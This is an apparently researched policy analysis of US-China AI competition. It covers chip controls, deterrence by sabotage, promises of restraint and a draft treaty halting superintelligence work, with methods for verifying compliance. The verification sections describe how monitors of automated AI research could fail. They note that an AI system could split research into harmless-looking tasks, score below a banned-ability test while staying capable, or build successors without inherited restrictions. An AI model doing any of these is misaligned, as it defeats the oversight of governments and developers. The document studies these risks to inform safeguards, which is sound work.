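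The next exchange was due by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November, but this does not establish that the session took place.

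Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement on military decisions does not limit how much of their research companies can automate.

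Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. In his view, China is near enough to the AI frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### The charge that a slowdown protects the American lead

Chinese state media treated Amodei's September essay as a competitive move. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst whom Qi quotes, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. "No company will actually slow down," he predicted. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and warned that excluding China from global AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports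 that China Daily compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show that Ma's prediction was too strong. But the critics are right that Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, and he doesn't hide it. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and China's remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

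These articles are better evidence of China's public position than of what its leaders privately fear. The Chinese government does take the risk seriously enough that its standards agency and internet regulator have warned in official documents that AI may develop beyond human control. China Daily argued that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. The United States could test that position by offering to relax some chip controls once both countries had accepted the same limit and each could check that the other was keeping it.

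### Keeping the lead through chip controls

Amodei would use chip controls to hold China back and spend some of the resulting time on safety. Chips are a physical product that China can't yet make as well as its competitors can. The most advanced chip Chinese companies may buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent describes as second tier. Until recently, however, they could rent better chips in other countries.

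A US rule issued on 16 November is meant to close that gap. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting rules.

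The limit is low enough to prevent a frontier training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 750 would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills. But the limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected places and use them for small experiments or to run AI agents that do research. If small experiments can substitute for large ones, which Chan and colleagues leave open, the rule would slow automated research much less than training.

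Enforcement has been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, in 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). In early 2025 the department said it would replace an older rule on global chip sales, but did not do so until November 2026. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The delay was longer than any estimate of America's lead. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, so a government that values good relations may not always enforce its own controls.

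This strategy depends on China not learning too much about what American companies are doing, because a stolen model or research method could wipe out the lead regardless of chip supplies. It also assumes that Chinese leaders will accept being held back. They have reason not to if they believe what American executives say about the technology. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an early 2025 interview with Schneider, Amodei compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all brilliant enough to win Nobel Prizes in any field. A government that expected its rival to gain such a capability might retaliate, for instance by restricting exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need.

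Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it wants to develop its own chips, and he thinks it is "probably many years behind". If a Chinese company matched the best American models using domestic chips, that would show the controls were no longer delaying China much. An earlier warning would be if the gap between American and Chinese models kept shrinking after the new rule took effect.

Chip controls also improve safety only if American companies use the extra time for it. No American law requires them to, and Trump treats the lead over China as something to extend. Anthropic's six-week delay used up a little of that lead, but a government that wanted to use more of it for safety would need a domestic limit, such as a waiting period.

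### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to restrain a rival. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred attacks during the Cold War. If a state tried to get superintelligence for itself, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and knowing this would keep any state from trying.

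The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states already have these options, because data centres are large and vulnerable. They want governments to make the threat more stable by stating in advance how they would respond, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough of their projects to avoid mistaken attacks. They regard self-improving AI as a likely reason for a state to sabotage a rival's project.

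A state can deter only what it can detect. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies could reliably tell how close a rival was. METR's estimate at Anthropic supports him, since it was imprecise even with internal data, and foreign spies would usually have less information. They could count chips and measure electricity use, but an improvement in research methods might not change either.

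Mistaken attacks could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose analysts assess 200 projects, ten of which are attempts to gain a permanent lead. The analysts correctly flag nine of those ten, but also wrongly flag one in ten of the other 190, or 19 projects. A state that attacked every flagged project would carry out 28 attacks, 19 of them on projects that posed no such threat.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack that everyone can see. Under the AI strategy, a state would have to strike first, on the basis of a forecast, and the target might retaliate. If the state expects retaliation to be worse than its rival's success, its threat to strike is not credible.

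Other experts doubt that the danger would justify an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites several who think that even a country with sole possession of very powerful AI probably could not defeat a nuclear-armed rival safely, because it would have to prevent almost all retaliation. But a state that feared such an advantage might still attack, even if its fear was mistaken.

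Deterrence by sabotage therefore assumes that a rival knows a lot about the leader's projects and fears them more than it fears war. It would fail if a state discovered a breakthrough only after the fact, or if developers could resume from saved copies elsewhere within days of an attack. The worst failure would be a cyberattack that everyone recognised as sabotage and that led to escalating reprisals. Companies also have a reason to hide their automated research from the governments that would need to see it, which further weakens deterrence as a limit on recursive self-improvement.

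### Restraint by the leading state

Patell and Guest start from the same danger of a preventive attack but want the leading country to make its rivals less afraid. They propose that the United States convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They call such a use of AI "trampling". Their strategy concerns how a country uses its advantage and would not stop it from developing superintelligence.

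An adversary considering an attack has to estimate the chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States would get it, and that the United States would then trample its rivals. As an invented example, suppose it puts these probabilities at 50%, 60% and 40%, which makes the combined risk 12%. If losing its sovereignty would be ten times as bad as fighting a war, and a war would remove the danger, it attacks whenever the risk exceeds 10%. Cutting the last probability from 40% to 30% lowers the combined risk to 9% and prevents the attack. But if the adversary were certain of the first two points, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of being trampled was below 10%. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is much more practical while rivals are still unsure.

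Even a sincere promise is hard to believe in these circumstances. The threat of sanctions or a damaged reputation may deter a country today but would matter little once it became far more powerful than everyone else. Its leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once they have that power. Spending a lot of money to show good intentions doesn't solve this, because an aggressive state would spend the money too and wait. It gains even more than a peaceful state does by avoiding a preventive attack.

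A more convincing signal has to make breaking the promise impossible or damaging to whoever made it. Patell and Guest discuss the following measures, among others, and suggest combining several because each is weak alone.

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | The rival learns what American officials want and may notice if their aims change | Private assurances cost nothing to give |
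| Rules on respecting sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave | Models would tend to refuse to help with trampling | Users can often get around such rules, and rivals can't easily check them |
| Limits built into chips | Models could not have certain dangerous abilities | The technology may take several years, and general research could still lead to new weapons |
| Less secrecy for weapons developed with AI | More members of Congress could object to their use | The change might suggest that such weapons are close |
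| More congressional control over first strikes and covert action | A president would pay a higher political price for breaking the promise | Congress has not passed earlier bills to strengthen its war powers |
| American chips held in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise | The United States might take them back by force |
| Weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The United States could not use them to strike first | Engineers would have to define an attack in terms a machine could reliably detect |

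Whether a measure works could depend on its details. An earlier war powers bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack carried out by AI could be over in hours and involve no soldiers, so it might not count. If chips were held abroad, American companies could keep using them remotely, but the amount would have to be large enough to matter to a country that AI had made much richer.

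Recursive self-improvement makes any restriction on the models themselves harder to maintain. A model that refuses to help with trampling could still help build a successor that does not refuse. Patell and Guest consider requiring each model to help only with successors that keep the same restriction. This would be technically very difficult, and it could be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a model's goals. If the original restriction contained a mistake, the models would resist correction and pass the mistake on to their successors.

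The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions offers a rival little protection, although it resembles restraint. A president could personally order an attack planned by AI and still have kept a person involved in the decision. A promise not to carry out such an attack at all would be stronger.

Restraint might remove one reason for haste in AI research, though it would not slow the research directly. A government that feared for its survival could push its developers to take reckless risks to keep up. Restraint would ease that pressure only if the rival knew about the American measures, believed they would last, and feared being trampled more than being permanently poorer or less influential. If Chinese leaders kept preparing to attack American data centres after the United States had accepted burdensome restrictions, that would suggest the measures had not convinced them. If they stopped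 those preparations but raced just as hard, their main fear was probably losing the competition, and a promise not to trample them would do little to slow the race.

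## A draft treaty to halt the work, and how it would be checked

Chip controls, threats of sabotage and promises of restraint would all leave the United States and China competing to build more capable AI. A treaty could stop both countries at once if each could verify that the other was complying. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on AI risk, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They offer its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise, and acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it.

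### The treaty article by article

Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or hinder reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere, and requires them to prevent anyone within their borders from developing it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the practical limits apply to training, chips and research. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose.

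Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. At first its only members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. A technical body tracks chips and reviews training day to day. The drafters chose these two countries because they lead in AI and could together persuade or pressure nearly everyone else. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years.

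Article IV limits training by the number of computing operations used.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an official list |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

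According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations, which is 100 times the treaty's upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing power instead.

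Articles V to VII cover chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, its owner would have to switch it off.

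Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites
- designs for better AI chips
- better ways to manufacture them

Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Under Article IX, each member would set penalties, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

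Article X lets members use their own intelligence services and request inspections of suspicious sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the council needs consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. This is a serious flaw in a treaty meant for two countries that do not trust each other. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled these inspections, gives the inspected state no right to refuse. Taking away the suspected country's vote would fix the flaw, though both governments might then be less willing to sign.

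Article XI gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council may then order extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. Article XII goes much further, letting a member sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its site if there is credible evidence that the project is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. Other members promise not to retaliate. That promise would not bind a country outside the treaty, so attacking one would carry the same danger of escalation as deterrence by sabotage.

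Under Article XIII, officials test newly trained models to see whether the limits need tightening. Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the treaty. Article XV requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large groups of chips. A country determined to race might refuse, and the drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

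No article specifies when the treaty takes effect. An appendix describes six stages, which the drafters call hypothetical:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance.
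3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment and on AI's social and political effects.
6. They develop superintelligence once they can do so safely.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but it does not include advance notice of training runs.

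### Why the treaty restricts research as well

A cap on computing power gets looser as algorithms improve. The drafters rely on an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer at the cap could train a model that would take 3^5, or 243, times the cap to train today. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, the factor would be 6^5, or 7,776.

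| Yearly gain in efficiency | How much looser the cap is after five years | Time until a run of 10^24 operations matches one of 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | about 778 million times | 1.1 years |

Researchers disagree about which row is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed for pretraining halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Chan and colleagues' doubling every 4.5 months is a gain of slightly more than six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds gains of between 2 and 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but calls this method quite unreliable. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives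 a range of 3 to 60.

These rates may be too high for a world that has stopped building larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the biggest improvements help mainly in large training runs. One estimate of the total gain over a decade is 22,000 times, but for runs of only 10^16 operations the gain could be as little as 20 times. The treaty's cap is 100 million times larger than those runs, so the difference would probably be much smaller at the cap. Even so, part of the historical gain may depend on growth in training runs that the treaty would stop.

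Automated research could speed up algorithmic progress. If progress became ten times as fast, five years of gains would arrive in six months, and the cap would become 243 times looser, leaving the technical body little time to respond. A single discovery could also outpace the inspectors. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. They also worry that a different approach to AI might need far less computing.

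Small, unmonitored groups of chips would become more dangerous too. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After five years of threefold yearly gains in efficiency, they could produce an equally capable model in three days. To keep providing the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about one chip within two and a half years, and officials would eventually have to monitor home computers.

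A ban on research alone would also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so developers could keep making better models with existing methods. The argument for restricting both research and computing is therefore sound if the halt has to last for years, but a cap on computing might be enough for a pause of a few months.

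### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors would start with new chips, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them. For existing chips, officials would compare owners' declarations with the sales records of manufacturers and server companies, then visit sites to look for missing chips.

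Smuggling leaves gaps in those records. The drafters think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could reach the treaty's upper limit in under three hours.

Large sites are easier to find because they use more power. A single H100 uses about 700 watts, and satellites can detect the substations, power lines and waste heat of a big data centre. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

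| Number of H100s | Power used by the chips alone | Time to perform 10^24 operations | When officials should have registered all groups of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | about 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest sites, each deadline falls at about the time a group of that size could finish a prohibited run. But this timetable is in an appendix, and Article V gives countries only 120 days to register everything, so a country that followed the timetable would be in breach for well over a year. Negotiators would need to write the staggered deadlines into the treaty itself.

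Satellites, sales records, inspections and informants are already available for checking compliance, but secure chips that report their own location are still at the proposal stage. A software update could add tracking to some current chips, but owners could refuse to install it and a capable government could probably defeat it. The drafters expect secure versions to take two to five more years of research.

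### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Training repeatedly updates the model's weights, which affects how much power a chip draws.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other computing tasks. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. They also tried to disguise training as inference, and some disguises were much harder to detect than others. An operator can't simply use software to falsify an outside probe's readings.

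This result came from one chip of one type. At the same error rate, a single reading from each of 10,000 chips would give about 300 wrong answers. Repeated readings would correct random errors but not errors the operator caused deliberately. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the idea to a whole site with one meter, but it uses modelled power data, so nobody has yet shown that it works in a real data centre.

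Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables would block large training runs while still allowing inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as feasible with existing technology but with numerous drawbacks. The treaty would ban the development of better distributed training methods, which could make the restriction useless.

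A third check is for operators to declare what their chips did and for inspectors to repeat a sample of the work. If an operator falsified 1% of its declarations, inspectors who repeated 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. A cheating operator could have blamed a mismatch on small rounding differences, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that current software gives exactly the same results each time if the inspectors know a few key settings. Repeating work tests only the jobs that the operator declares, so inspectors would also have to account for the chips' total use to rule out undeclared work.

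### Detecting AI systems that do AI research

Recursive self-improvement can continue without a large training run, because AI systems in a permitted data centre could devise better training methods and test them on small models. Most of this work would be indistinguishable from other inference in power-meter readings.

The tests involve training, but the runs can be small. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations, for around half of the innovations in two leading models. The treaty requires no approval for runs of that size, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s could carry out about 850 such runs a day. But promising ideas often fail at larger scale, so researchers would eventually need bigger runs that inspectors could see.

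The drafters wrote in 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much through inference. They warned that once systems could do this, governments would have to monitor inference too, with more intrusive methods. Anthropic's figures on automated research have since made the drafters' assumption about what AI systems can do much weaker.

| Method | What it could reveal about automated research | State of development |
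|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Experiments that train models, but not reasoning or writing code | Tested on one chip, modelled for whole sites |
| Repeating declared work | False declarations, but not whether the work was allowed | Early research |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Whether declared inputs and outputs match what entered and left | Proposed device |
| Automatic review of prompts and outputs | Research itself, if the AI system does not disguise it | Companies use similar filters, but cannot prove to outsiders that they cover everything |
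| Running only approved models | Prevents research if no approved model is good at it | Chips cannot yet reliably prove which model they run |
| Automatic review of code | New training methods | Tools exist for finding bugs and need adapting |
| Resident auditors and interviews | Projects that staff know about | In use in other industries |

Several of these methods would have to work together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a hash (a short code calculated from the data) of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could later ask for the original data, use the hash to check that nobody altered it, and repeat the computation to confirm which model produced the data. A filter would look for prohibited research only after these checks.

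The device would not detect work that stayed inside the data centre. This matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor and the successor can start work without any result leaving the building. Inspectors would therefore also need to see the internal workload.

AI research also looks much like ordinary programming. If a data centre handled 100 million requests a day and the filter wrongly flagged one in 1,000, reviewers would face 100,000 false alarms a day. A filter that needed stronger evidence to flag a request would produce fewer, but an AI system could then split its research into harmless-looking tasks. Approving models in advance avoids the need to judge each request. Scher suggests that computer code might be limited to 5% of a new model's training data, and that the model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research.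 As with any test for a banned ability, a model might score below the limit and still be a good researcher.

Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would miss small groups of chips. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly available models take about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, the most the treaty allows outside monitored facilities, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with that many chips could probably run one of these models in secret, though it would work far more slowly than the thousands of copies a large data centre can run.

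Whistleblowers could reveal projects that no instrument would find. The treaty would protect them from retaliation and offer their families asylum. Scher would also consider paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. But automation leaves fewer people who could talk. If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 500 people would have a 99% chance of exposure, while one with five people and many AI systems would have a 5% chance.

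These methods could make it risky to hide a large automated research programme in a declared data centre, but they could not yet give a government confidence that no such research is taking place. The best time to stop such research is before anyone trains an AI system that can do it well, and developers may already have passed that point.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

Both critics and supporters worry about secret sites. The drafters reply that big projects need chips, electricity and many people, any of which could reveal them. This is convincing for large training runs but not for a small group of chips running a capable research model, and Scher himself calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. A secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can automate research, after which it needs only chips. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty would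 at least have inspectors, but their chances of finding secret sites depend on how soon it takes effect.

Restricting research also limits scientific freedom. The drafters say they dislike this and want the ban to be as narrow as possible, exempting medical and other specialised AI. They point out that the United States already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. Their argument that a long halt needs a research ban is convincing, but their promise to keep the ban narrow is less so. A method that makes a medical model learn from less data might also improve a general-purpose one. The draft lets officials redraw the boundary, covers teaching as well as publication, and could extend to forms of AI beyond machine learning. Scientists would need quick rulings and an independent body to hear appeals.

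Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. The estimate is less useful if most researchers are AI systems, because prison would not deter them.

Critics also fear that the treaty would concentrate power in whoever enforced it. The drafters answer that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. That is a good reason to accept some strong public authority, but it does not justify this arrangement, in which the United States and China can change the treaty by themselves and any other country that leaves must give up its large groups of chips. More members on the council and an independent court would reduce the danger of abuse but slow decisions.

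The loss of benefits is easier to justify in the short term, because people could keep using current models and the treaty allows specialised ones for medicine and science. But the drafters think the halt could last for decades, which might delay treatments that only more capable AI would discover. They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. That is a strong reason for a long halt if you accept the estimate, but not if you think the risk is one in 10,000 or that capable AI could solve alignment within a few years. The drafters consider the plan to automate alignment research an irresponsible gamble, partly because the first systems able to help might be unsafe. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't show that the halt must last for decades.

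The drafters concede that the treaty lacks political support. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that a prepared text would then save time. Having one ready is useful, but leaders may not be persuaded in time, or at all. In the meantime, chips spread, algorithms improve and developers automate more of their research. Barnett considers the last two changes almost impossible to reverse.

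He therefore recommends steps that governments could take without agreeing to a halt, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing monitoring equipment and requiring companies to report how far they have automated research. He thinks intrusive checks on AI are possible if leaders become worried enough, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. The preparations would be worthwhile even if leaders never became that worried, because a government that wanted only to slow AI down would need much of the same equipment and information.
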